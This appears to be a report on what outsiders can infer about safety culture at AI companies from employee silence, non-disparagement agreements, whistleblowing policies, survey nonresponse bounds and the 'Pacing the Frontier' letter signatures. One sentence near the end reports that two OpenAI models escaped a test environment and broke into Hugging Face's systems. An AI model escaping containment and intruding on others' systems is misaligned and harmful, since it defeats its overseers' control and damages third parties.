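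Asking people for their opinions when they join a company records how those opinions were spread before anyone left, much as firing dummy bullets at planes would have shown Wald where hits landed before any planes were lost. The company needs a list of everyone who joined, with departure dates, and answers from each person in their first few weeks and again later. It also needs a way to reach people after they leave. It must persuade them that they can answer candidly, which is difficult if they have signed agreements not to criticize it.

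A study of an organization's employees has to include everyone from the time they are hired. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* avoided part of the bias from early departures by including only workers hired after the study period began. But it also required three years on the job, so it missed anyone who left sooner, and the researchers acknowledged that those people may have been different. An AI company that surveyed only employees with a year's service would make the same mistake and miss the people who decided most quickly that joining was a bad choice.

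A company can't learn about people who never joined by following a cohort of recruits. It could ask those who turned down its job offers why they did so, and compare the first-week answers of successive cohorts. If 30% of one year's recruits were worried on arrival and only 10% of the next year's were, either the company was attracting different people or opinion had shifted across the field.

Growth makes these comparisons more important. Leogao wrote that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year. Suppose the invented company also doubled, to 2,000 people, in its first year. It would have to hire 1,160 people, including replacements for those who left. If 10% of the new hires were worried, the worried share of the staff would fall from 30% to 16% in that year, again without anyone changing their mind. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been at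 the company for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He is an outsider, and his estimate is based on the company's age and growth. If it is roughly right, more than half of the people in a staff survey today couldn't have taken part in one a year ago.

### What outsiders can reconstruct

Outsiders can learn a good deal about who joined and who left, mostly from online professional profiles. Fortune (2026) published estimates by Zeki, a data firm, that Anthropic gained 22 people for each one who left in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At Google DeepMind, the ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. New recruits will probably change the mix of opinions far more than departures do when the ratio is 22, but departures could matter a great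 deal when it is 2.

TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports figures from the investment firm SignalFire. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. In the invented company 71% remain after two years, so its overall turnover is realistic. But 71% would also remain if worried and contented people left at the same rate, and the worried share would then stay at 30%. Retention figures can't distinguish between these cases, because professional profiles don't record what people thought of their employer.

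Where employees go after they leave is only weak evidence about a company's safety culture. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Some may have preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, but SignalFire attributed the difference partly to Anthropic being the "hot new startup".

Outsiders can better judge how departures have changed a workforce when they can identify a group whose work implies concern about safety. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. About 30 people there had worked on the safety of future, more powerful AI, and only about 16 remained in August 2024 after steady departures that year. The article names several who had left, so readers could check part of the count. The group lost nearly half its members in months, a much faster rate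 than in SignalFire's figures, where OpenAI lost a third of a cohort in two years.

This suggests that safety researchers were leaving unusually fast, though the two groups differ in more than their jobs. OpenAI had dissolved one of its main safety teams that May, and people often leave when their team closes, whatever it worked on. Kokotajlo had quit in April, so he must have learned of the later departures from others, and he couldn't explain why everyone had left. A better comparison would start with two lists of names from the same date, perhaps the names on a safety paper and those on a technical paper about something else from the same company. An outsider could count how many people on each list had left two years later, then ask all of them why they had stayed or left.

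## What can be learned from employees who stay silent

A cohort study takes years and needs the company's help, but outsiders can learn something from employees' silence in the meantime. If a company had skipped a safety test, some employees would know, and one of them might have said so by now. Their silence is therefore evidence that the company didn't skip the test, and a likelihood ratio can express how strong that evidence is.

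### The arithmetic of silence

Take the invented company again, and the claim that it skipped a required safety test before a launch. Suppose that 50 employees would know if it had, and that each would disclose it publicly with probability d, whatever the others did. The chance that all 50 stay silent is

(1 − d)⁵⁰.

If the company skipped the test, and each of its 50 employees would independently disclose this with probability d, the probability that all of them stay silent is (1 − d)⁵⁰. If the company ran the test, they have nothing to disclose, so that probability is 1, ignoring false alarms. The likelihood ratio is therefore (1 − d)⁵⁰, and the closer it is to 0, the more strongly their silence counts against the claim that the company skipped the test.

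If a test was skipped and each of 50 witnesses would independently speak up with probability 20%, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, so their silence almost rules out a skipped test. If each would speak up with probability only 2%, the chance that all stay silent is 36%, and an outsider who first put the probability of a skipped test at 20% should lower it only to 8%.

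| Chance that each witness speaks | Chance that all 50 stay silent | Probability of a skipped test, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 18% |
| 1% | 61% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% | 8% |
| 5% | 8% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.0014% | 0.0004% |

People who say "if it were that bad, we would have heard" are assuming something like the bottom row. They need a reason to think witnesses at this company speak so readily. Given what public critics of AI companies risk, 2% may well be the better guess.

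The number of witnesses matters too. If only three people know about the skipped test, and each has a 20% chance of speaking up, there is still a 51% chance that all of them stay silent. Silence is therefore most useful for judging claims about things many employees would notice, and provides little evidence about what a few executives decided in a meeting.

### Why 50 witnesses don't count as 50

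Multiplying 0.8 by itself 50 times is correct only if the witnesses decide independently, and colleagues don't. They have similar contracts and often own shares in their employer. If the company fires someone who objected, all 50 are likely to hear about it.

Suppose the outsider thinks the company is equally likely to be open, with each of the 50 witnesses having a 20% chance of speaking, or fearful, with each having a 2% chance. If the company skipped the test, the chance that all 50 stay silent is 0.0014% in an open company and 36% in a fearful one, for an average of about 18%. Someone who ignored the shared climate would treat the witnesses as independent, each with the average 11% chance of speaking, and get only 0.3%. That mistake would make silence look like about 60 times stronger evidence against a skipped test than it is.

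A shared restraint also limits how much an outsider can learn from silence. If there is a 10% chance that something would stop every witness from speaking, the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.1, however many witnesses there are. An outsider who started with a 20% probability that there was a problem could never get below about 2.4%. Finding out whether such a restraint exists is then more useful than finding more silent people. It also helps to look for witnesses it wouldn't stop, such as contractors or people at a partner company.

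An employee who knows that 49 colleagues saw the same thing may also stay silent in the hope that one of them will take the risk of speaking. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied people who can reveal checkable information but lose something by doing so. Under some conditions, the more one of them reveals, the less another does, and adding informed people can leave the audience worse off. In the invented company, 10 witnesses who each speak with probability 5% would all stay silent about 60% of the time. If having 50 witnesses lowered each one's probability to 1%, the chance that all of them stay silent would still be about 60%.

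### When silence is bad news

This report has so far treated employees' silence as mildly good news about a company. Economists' well-known argument that silence should be read as bad news concerns people who hide facts about themselves or their own products.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can check or the law forbids false advertising. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should assume that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavorable. The salesman then does best by revealing everything.

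Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and buyers assume that a silent seller has average quality, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 will reveal it to avoid being taken for a 3. Buyers who notice this will conclude that silent sellers have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so sellers with a 3 will speak up as well. The remaining silent sellers have a 1 or 2, which average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 will also speak up. In the end only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers are right to assume that a silent seller has the lowest quality.

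The accounting theorist Ronald Dye found in 1985 that this process stops early if a silent party may have nothing to tell. Suppose that half of all sellers don't know their product's quality. If the informed sellers with a 1 or 2 stay silent with them and the other informed sellers speak, the average quality among silent sellers is about 2.6. A seller with a 2 therefore does better by staying silent, while a seller with a 3 does better by speaking. Silence still suggests below-average quality, but a buyer who assumed the worst would now be wrong most of the time.

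Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory how people respond to silence. One participant, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other then guessed the number. The guesser earned more the closer the guess was, and the sender earned more the higher it was. Every sender had a number and everyone knew the rules, so silence couldn't mean that the sender had nothing to reveal, as it can in Dye's account, and the right response to it was to guess 1.

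Senders almost always revealed the highest numbers, but some withheld the middle ones, which was in their interest because receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. When Jin and colleagues asked participants what they expected the other side to do, senders were accurate on average, but receivers underestimated how selectively senders withheld numbers. Most receivers allowed for this either almost fully or hardly at all, much as Enke's participants either accounted for the hidden numbers or ignored them. People still made the mistake even when they took turns as senders.

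Receivers improved when they learned the true number immediately after every round. They improved much more slowly when feedback was delayed or only general, and when they also kept the same role throughout, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Readers of news about AI companies are worse off than any of these participants because they may never learn what a silent person knew.

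An employee differs from the salesman in Milgrom's model. The bad news is about the company, but the employee who reveals it suffers the consequences. An employee with good news has little to gain by sharing it, because few engineers care whether strangers suspect them of hiding something. Nobody has a reason to go first, so the process that forces sellers to speak never starts. Dye's condition also nearly always holds, because most employees know nothing about any particular test. It would therefore be a mistake to assume the worst about silent employees.

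Milgrom's argument applies much better to the company than to its employees. A company knows whether it ran a required test and could often easily publish the date. If it declines to give reporters the date, readers should become more suspicious, although it may be protecting a trade secret. A company that answers questions about its tests by pointing to its employees' silence is offering weaker evidence than it could.

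### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

For years, hundreds of former OpenAI employees were bound by the same agreement, which outsiders didn't know about. According to the 2024 essay *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI had asked departing employees since at least 2017 to agree never to criticize the company and to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for whatever damages OpenAI suffered.

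OpenAI pressed people to sign by threatening their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. If they refused, it could take the shares back or stop them from selling. Many people's shares were worth millions of dollars. One early employee pointed out that the threat applied only to people who left after 2019, because OpenAI was purely a nonprofit before then and had no shares to give.

The secrecy clause misled outsiders more than the ban on criticism did, because someone who knows about a ban can allow for it. Before the spring of 2024, outsiders had little reason to suspect a ban and could easily have mistaken the silence of several hundred former employees for contentment. Many current employees didn't know about the agreement either.

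In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper published the documents at Vox, and OpenAI soon began emailing former employees to release them from terms of their agreements. Some emails stated that the company "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", while others lifted only the bans on criticism and on recruiting OpenAI's staff. Whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to fine the company for each improper agreement. Senator Chuck Grassley said that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*.

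The release didn't cover everyone. In a Future of Life Institute survey in November 2025, OpenAI said that it still had non-disparagement agreements where both sides had promised not to criticize each other, and that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures.

### Canaries

Since people who were still under the agreement couldn't say so, the essay proposed that former OpenAI employees who were free to criticize the company should announce it, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. The proposal was based on the warrant canary, a notice on a company's website saying that it has never received a secret government demand for customers' data. If a demand arrives, the company removes the notice, and readers can infer why.

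The essay estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreement, and only five had publicly reported being released from it. It inferred that OpenAI probably hadn't emailed everyone. But five announcements could also mean that few of the people released chose to announce it. Suppose OpenAI had released 475 of 500 signers, and five of them announced it. Of the 495 silent people, 25 would still be under the agreement, or 5.1%, compared with 5.0% of all signers. A particular person's silence would then tell us almost nothing about whether they had been released. We can learn much from silence only if nearly everyone who is released announces it. If 95% of them had, about half of the silent people would still be under the agreement.

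One former employee said they kept quiet because OpenAI's email lifted the ban on criticizing the company but not the duty to hide the agreement's existence. They didn't feel free to announce their release until OpenAI gave permission. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, suggested that others were still worried about retaliation, were taking their time or didn't want to be associated with a controversy.

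Piper had better evidence than the number of announcements. She had spoken with about six former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. If OpenAI had released only half of all signers, picked at random, the chance that all six would be released was about 1 in 64. Six people who were willing to talk to a reporter aren't a random sample, but she had found them before anyone knew whom OpenAI would release, and she heard the same from many others afterwards. She concluded that the release was broad and that most of those released had not commented.

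The essay raised particular concern about former employees who now worked in AI policy or tested AI systems for safety. It argued that they would want to clear up doubts about their independence, so their silence was more suspicious. That is a reasonable argument for expecting them to be more likely to speak. But Hilton replied that they also have an unusual reason to avoid public disputes about particular companies, because they don't want to seem partisan.

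Hilton objected mainly to the essay's claim that signers had promised not to do anything that might harm OpenAI's finances. He thought the clause only stopped people from taking away the company's business relationships, and a note was added to the essay saying he might be right. He still considered it highly inappropriate for OpenAI to have used these agreements so widely and secretly. Because suing a critic would have looked terrible, he thought the agreements' effect depended mostly on how restricted each signer felt, and some may not have noticed the clause at all.

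One signer, evidently Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, supported this in a comment. She had assumed that the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and the risk to her shares had never affected what she said. In her experience three other things did more to keep safety researchers quiet:

- Confidentiality agreements prevent them from using anything they observed inside a company.
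- AI companies have informal power. A company can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, for example, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.
- Many researchers want to be neutral experts, not campaigners.

All three remained after the 2024 release from the non-disparagement agreements. If Barnes is right, the release would have raised speaking rates only a little. Comparing public statements from before and after it could help test that prediction. But Barnes is only one person, and she left early enough to have sold all her shares. People who still had millions of dollars at stake may have paid more attention to the threat.

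### A letter with few details

Unlike a ban on criticism, a duty to keep everything learned at work confidential still lets people give their opinion of a company. But they can't support that opinion with the events that led them to it, so outsiders hear general alarm without specific claims that a single document could prove.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and asked companies to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organization.

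Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, found the charges thin. In the accompanying New York Times article, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer accepted that confidentiality might explain the lack of detail, and predicted that readers would take the letter as confirming what they already thought about AI safety.

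Confidentiality agreements can explain why signers leave out details, but the missing details still aren't evidence that something serious happened. Suppose signers who had witnessed something serious would leave out the details 80% of the time because of their agreements, while signers who had witnessed nothing specific would always leave them out. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8, so the missing details are only slight evidence that there was nothing to tell. Replacing 80% with a higher figure could raise the ratio to 1 at most.

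The anonymous process the signers asked for would have made the question easier to answer. If they could have given details to an independent organization but gave none, confidentiality would no longer have been a good excuse.

### What published whistleblowing policies protect

When interpreting employees' silence, outsiders should consider whether those employees have a safe way to report problems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only two of nine leading AI companies had a public whistleblowing policy as of June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, also scored the quality of each company's protections out of 10.

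| Company | Public policy | Overall score | Score for protecting disclosure to the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety policy | 5.7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | No, only a code of conduct | 5.6 | 10 |
| Meta | No, only a code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No, only a code of ethics | 0.5 | 0 |
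| Mistral | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | No | 0 | 0 |

The Future of Life Institute gave zero wherever it had no information, in effect following Milgrom's advice to assume the worst. AIWI reasoned similarly about OpenAI's first policy, from 2024, arguing that other companies' systems were unlikely to be stronger because none had published a policy. Google's higher score than OpenAI's seems to contradict this, but it rests heavily on Google's own answers to a survey. Milgrom's argument requires statements that the audience can check, and outsiders can't check an unpublished policy.

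The scores are rough even where a policy is public. OpenAI scored zero on whether anonymous reporters and investigators can communicate with each other, although its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes a hotline that allows this.

OpenAI's policy protects good-faith reports made inside the company and to outside authorities, including regulators and Congress. Employees can go to an authority without telling OpenAI first. The policy puts AI safety concerns in a separate category. The compliance team reviews them with experts and may pass them on to senior leaders or a board committee, but this review isn't a formal investigation. The policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. It mentions protection for going public only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. When OpenAI (2026)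 published the policy, it added that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects.

Anthropic's policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees can report anonymously to the officer in charge of those rules, or to Anthropic's president if the report is about that officer. Other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that the company hadn't published. Anthropic promised to monitor how well the system works, which AIWI said no other leading AI company had done publicly.

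California's law on advanced AI has a similar focus. It protects certain employees who tell the authorities about catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

It's unclear how much protection the companies' promises add. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company, but warned that employees normally can't enforce an internal policy in court. AIWI also reported, citing SEC records, that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. But about three quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers had also started internally, so internal reporting is less dangerous than the 95% figure suggests.

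Some employees don't trust their company's reporting channels enough to ask about them. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for firms to publish their policies, one anonymous insider said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures, and another expected subtle consequences from using them. A company's conduct can also undercut its written policy. Meta scored fairly well for its protections, but it used a non-disparagement agreement to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

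Public silence can be harder to interpret when employees have a channel they trust for reporting problems privately. Suppose each of the 50 witnesses to the skipped test has a 20% chance of reporting it, and nine out of ten reports go to the company or a regulator rather than the public. Somebody would almost certainly report the problem, but each witness would have only a 2% chance of telling the public, so there would be a 36% chance that the public heard nothing.

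Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many safety reports they receive and what they do about them. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. A low count could mean that a company has few problems or that its staff don't trust the reporting system, so companies would also need to publish what share of their employees know about the system and would be willing to use it.

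## Setting upper and lower limits on how many employees share a view

To learn what share of its employees trust its reporting system, a company would have to ask them, and some wouldn't answer. This nonresponse leaves the same kind of gap as employees who never speak in public. Most survey reports treat the people who answered as typical of everyone. In 1989, the economist Charles Manski proposed starting instead from worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest values a share could take, whatever the unheard people think.

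### The bounds without any assumptions

Suppose that a fraction r of the staff answers a question, and a share m of those people say yes. They make up rm of the whole staff. The remaining 1 − r might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share lies between

rm and rm + (1 − r).

Suppose the invented company asks its 1,000 employees whether safety loses out to the schedule. Of the 600 who answer (60%), 150 say yes (25%). Critics then make up between 15% of all employees (150), if the other 400 would all have said no, and 55% (550), if they would all have said yes.

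The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the staff didn't answer. A company ten times as large with the same response rate would get a range just as wide. If the company has to give a single figure, the midpoint, 35%, is safest because it can't be wrong by more than 20 points. The usual figure of 25% could be 30 points too low.

The limits hold whatever the people who didn't answer think, provided everyone else answered truthfully. If some of the 450 people who said no were afraid to say yes, the true share could be above 55%. The lower limit of 15% is more reliable, because fear gives nobody a reason to make up a complaint.

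The same formula applies to public testimony, with the speakers as the respondents. In the example with 10 public critics and 4 other speakers, r is 1.4% and m is 71%, so between 10 and 996 of the 1,000 employees are critics, which is the earlier range of 1% to 99.6%. The testimony shows that there are at least ten critics, but by itself it is almost no evidence of how common their view is.

The usual complaint about such ranges is that they are too wide to use. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similar approach in a critique of Alfred Kinsey's report on male sexual behavior, but Cochran later decided the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also says that worst-case bounds are often uninteresting in practice, but that the idea is powerful when combined with other assumptions.

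Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, answers that researchers should acknowledge a wide range if the evidence leaves one. He argues that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger, which he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Weak assumptions are also easier for opponents to share. The company and its critics could both accept a range of 15% to 55%, because neither would have to concede anything about the 400 people who didn't answer. By contrast, people who argue over whether a few critics are "the tip of the iceberg" or "a vocal minority" are making what Manski calls dueling certitudes, contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions.

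Wide ranges can also settle a comparison. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) makes this point about distributions such as incomes. Suppose 90% of one company's staff answer a survey and 10% of them say yes, while at another company 80% answer and 40% of them say yes. The first company's range is 9% to 19% and the second's is 32% to 52%. The ranges don't overlap, so the second company has a larger share of critics, whatever the people who didn't answer think.

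A second survey of the same staff can narrow the range too. Suppose an outside organization repeats the question a week later, half the staff answer, and 60% of those who answer say yes. The range from this survey is 30% to 80%. If opinions haven't changed in a week, the true share must lie in both ranges, so it is between 30% and 55%. Manski uses this reasoning to combine data on patients of different doctors. If the two ranges didn't overlap, we would know that opinions had changed, that people had understood the questions differently, or that some hadn't answered truthfully.

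### What each assumption adds

Any further narrowing requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer. Here is what several would do to the result of the first survey:

| Assumption about the 400 who didn't answer | Range for the whole staff |
|---|---|
| None | 15% to 55% |
| They are at least as critical as those who answered | 25% to 55% |
| They are no more critical than those who answered | 15% to 25% |
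| They would say yes at between half and twice the rate of those who answered | 20% to 35% |
| Their rate is within 10 points of the rate among those who answered | 21% to 29% |
| They are just like those who answered | 25% |

In the fourth row, the share of critics among the 400 nonrespondents is between half and twice the respondents' 25%, or 12.5% to 50%. Between 50 and 200 of the nonrespondents would then be critics. Adding the 150 respondents who said yes gives 200 to 350 critics out of 1,000 employees.

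The ranges in the second and third rows overlap only at 25%, although the assumption behind each sounds modest. Someone who wants to play down the problem will tend to assume that contented employees don't bother with surveys, while someone who wants to play it up will tend to assume that worried employees are afraid to answer. The 600 answers provide no evidence for choosing between these assumptions.

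An estimate can depend more on assumptions about the people who didn't answer than on the answers themselves. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) illustrates this with a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The response rate was 1.4%, the same as the share of staff who speak in the running example. Of the respondents who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. That margin covers only random sampling error. A margin that also allows for any possible split among the 98.6% who did not respond gives an estimate of 50.1% plus or minus 49.3 points.

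Dominitz and Manski then tried some assumptions about the nonrespondents. About a third of voters identified with each party, so it might be reasonable to suppose that between 30% and 70% of the nonrespondents preferred Trump. This cuts the margin of error to 19.7 points. Alternatively, supporters of the candidate who is behind may be less willing to answer. If the nonrespondents were up to 10 points less favorable to Trump than the respondents were, the estimate is 49.5% plus or minus 5.1 points, which no longer shows a clear lead for Trump.

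A pollster has better grounds than an outsider to an AI company for choosing among such assumptions, because pollsters can regularly use election results to see how far off past polls were. Outsiders have no comparable way to find out what all of a company's employees thought.

Weighting the answers doesn't solve this problem. If few engineers answer, an analyst can count each engineer's answer for more, but that corrects only for differences between engineers and other staff, not for differences between the engineers who answered and those who didn't. Dominitz and Manski show that when nothing is known about the nonrespondents' views, knowing the respondents' backgrounds doesn't narrow the worst-case range.

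### When the assumptions fail

With public testimony, the most natural assumption is that critics are no more common among silent employees than among those who speak. This is the same as assuming a selection ratio of at least 1, meaning that critics speak at least as readily as everyone else. In the example, it lowers the upper limit from 99.6% to 71%, the share of critics among the speakers, but leaves the lower limit at 1%. To raise the lower limit, an outsider must also assume a maximum for the ratio. A ratio between 1 and 10 would give a range of 20% to 71%, which is still too wide to tell whether critics are a minority.

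It is reasonable to assume that critics hold back no more than admirers do if people can criticize the company with little harm to themselves. Evidence of this would be that former employees are free to criticize it and that known critics have kept their jobs and been promoted. Without such evidence, the assumption is risky. In the earlier example, where few of the 600 critics dared to speak, it would put the upper limit at 27%, when the true share was 60%.

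The half-to-twice assumption about the survey could be based on following up some of the people who didn't answer, or on an earlier survey on the same subject that nearly everyone completed. It is weaker if someone picked the numbers because they sounded moderate. The upper limit also excludes little when many respondents say yes, and if 60% had done so it would exclude nothing, because twice their rate would be 120%.

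The narrower range is most likely to be wrong when the employees with the most serious concerns also have the most reason to fear speaking up. Suppose that many critics at the invented company ignored the survey because they thought managers could trace their answers, and that 280 of the 400 nonrespondents are critics. That is 70% of nonrespondents, far above the assumed limit of 50%, or twice 25%. The true share among all staff is then 43%, which is outside the narrower range of 20% to 35% but inside the original range of 15% to 55%.

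### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the risk that AI will automate AI research and then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Their one request was that the US government support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" this kind of development.

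That evening, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures from each of three companies by its headcount. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces the figures. The last column adds the worst-case bounds:

| Company | Signatures | Headcount | Share who signed | Range for support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 9.8% to 100% |
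| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 3.3% to 100% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 1.9% to 100% |

An open letter collects only the names of people who agree with it, so the upper limit on how many employees share its view is 100% at every company. In a survey, every recorded "no" lowers that limit.

Trask's percentages are therefore lower limits on support for one sentence about policy. The signers asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, a request that ABC7 overstated in its headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Some plainly wanted more than the letter requested. Leo Gao, the OpenAI employee who had described selective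 hiring there under the name leogao, wrote in a comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Another signer at OpenAI was "not in favor of stopping", but a count of signatures doesn't distinguish between the two views.

The figures don't show that 90% of Anthropic's employees disagreed, since many may not have seen the letter by that evening. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signers, and by August 2 there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Unless the extra 190 people changed their minds in those five days, they already agreed with the request when they were counted as non-signers.

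Others may have objected to the letter without opposing a slower pace. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports several objections from people outside the companies. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". An employee who agreed with Sinofsky might refuse to sign while wanting a slowdown more than most signers do. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter played down the danger, and an employee could have declined to sign for that reason too.

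The differences between companies are equally hard to interpret. The share who signed was five times as high at Anthropic as at Google, but the ranges of possible support at the two companies overlap almost completely. If half the staff at each company agreed with the request, about one in five supporters signed at Anthropic, one in 15 at OpenAI and one in 26 at Google. The way the letter circulated could alone account for these differences. thezvi observed that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed, which suggests that the organizers concentrated on senior staff. Signatures can be good evidence about a small group like this. If eight of a company's ten research leads sign, support among them is at least 80%.

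### Employer endorsement and rough headcounts

OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the boss, which takes less courage than criticizing the company. This probably led some supporters to sign who would otherwise have kept quiet, bringing the minimum closer to the true level of support. But some people may have signed mainly to please their managers, and signatures from people who don't agree with the letter make the minimum too high.

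In an earlier letter, from February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI urged the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the Department of War use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous. In akrolsmir's copy of the July list, 24% of the signers (267 of 1,134) were anonymous. The lower share fits the idea that signing was less risky in July, but the comparison is rough because the letters also differed in subject and in who organized them.

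Almost 400 of the February signatures came from Google and the rest from OpenAI. In July, 350 came from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Someone ranking the two workforces by their concern about AI would get opposite results from the two letters.

Signing may have taken more courage at Meta. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". akrolsmir's copy has only 62 signers from Meta. This is weak evidence that fewer people there agreed, because Meta's employees didn't have the company's endorsement.

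The headcounts also add some uncertainty because Trask took them from LinkedIn, where some people keep an old employer on their profile and others have no profile. Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, which can count a person twice if the name also appears in their job title. akrolsmir's copy has slightly fewer signers from each company (533, 330 and 191), although some of the difference may be due to people who signed later that day.

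The signers and the headcount don't quite cover the same group, either. One Anthropic signer was a consultant, and one Google signer worked in its cloud business, while the headcount of 10,219 appears to be DeepMind's alone. Dividing by Google's total headcount, which is well over 100,000, would put the share below 0.2%.

For Anthropic, an inaccurate headcount is a minor problem compared with the nine tenths of the staff whose views the letter doesn't record. If LinkedIn's figure were off by 20% in either direction, the minimum would still be between 8% and 12%.

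Even a perfect count would not measure safety culture, because the request concerns what governments should do about the whole industry. Employees could agree with it whether they thought their own company was careful or reckless. Amodei signed it, and so did Jacob Coxon before he quit Anthropic. Some people may have signed because OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. We can't tell from their signatures whether they blamed OpenAI's habits, the competition between companies or the technology itself.

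### Making a decision with a range

A wide range is often good enough, because a decision may not depend on the exact share. The range supports a conclusion if the conclusion holds at every value in it. For example, a senator can learn from the letter that hundreds of AI employees support international work on pacing tools, but not that most AI employees do, because that would be false over much of the range.

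The same reasoning applies to the staff survey. Suppose the invented company's board has promised to bring in outside assessors if at least 10% of employees think the company puts its schedule ahead of safety. The range is 15% to 55%, so the board should bring them in, whatever the 400 nonrespondents think. If the threshold were 60%, the board would not have to bring them in. If it were 30%, which is inside the range, the board would need more responses or a defensible assumption about the nonrespondents' views.

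Sometimes a board has to decide before it can learn more. Suppose a full outside review costs $4 million and prevents all the losses from problems the critics have noticed. Without a review, these losses are $100,000 for each percentage point of staff who are critics. Between 15% and 55% of staff are critics, so the losses are between $1.5 million and $5.5 million. The review is worth its cost only if more than 40% of staff are critics, which is possible but far from certain.

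Manski describes several reasonable rules for such cases. One, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The review costs at most $4 million, while skipping it could cost $5.5 million, so under this rule the board should pay for the review.

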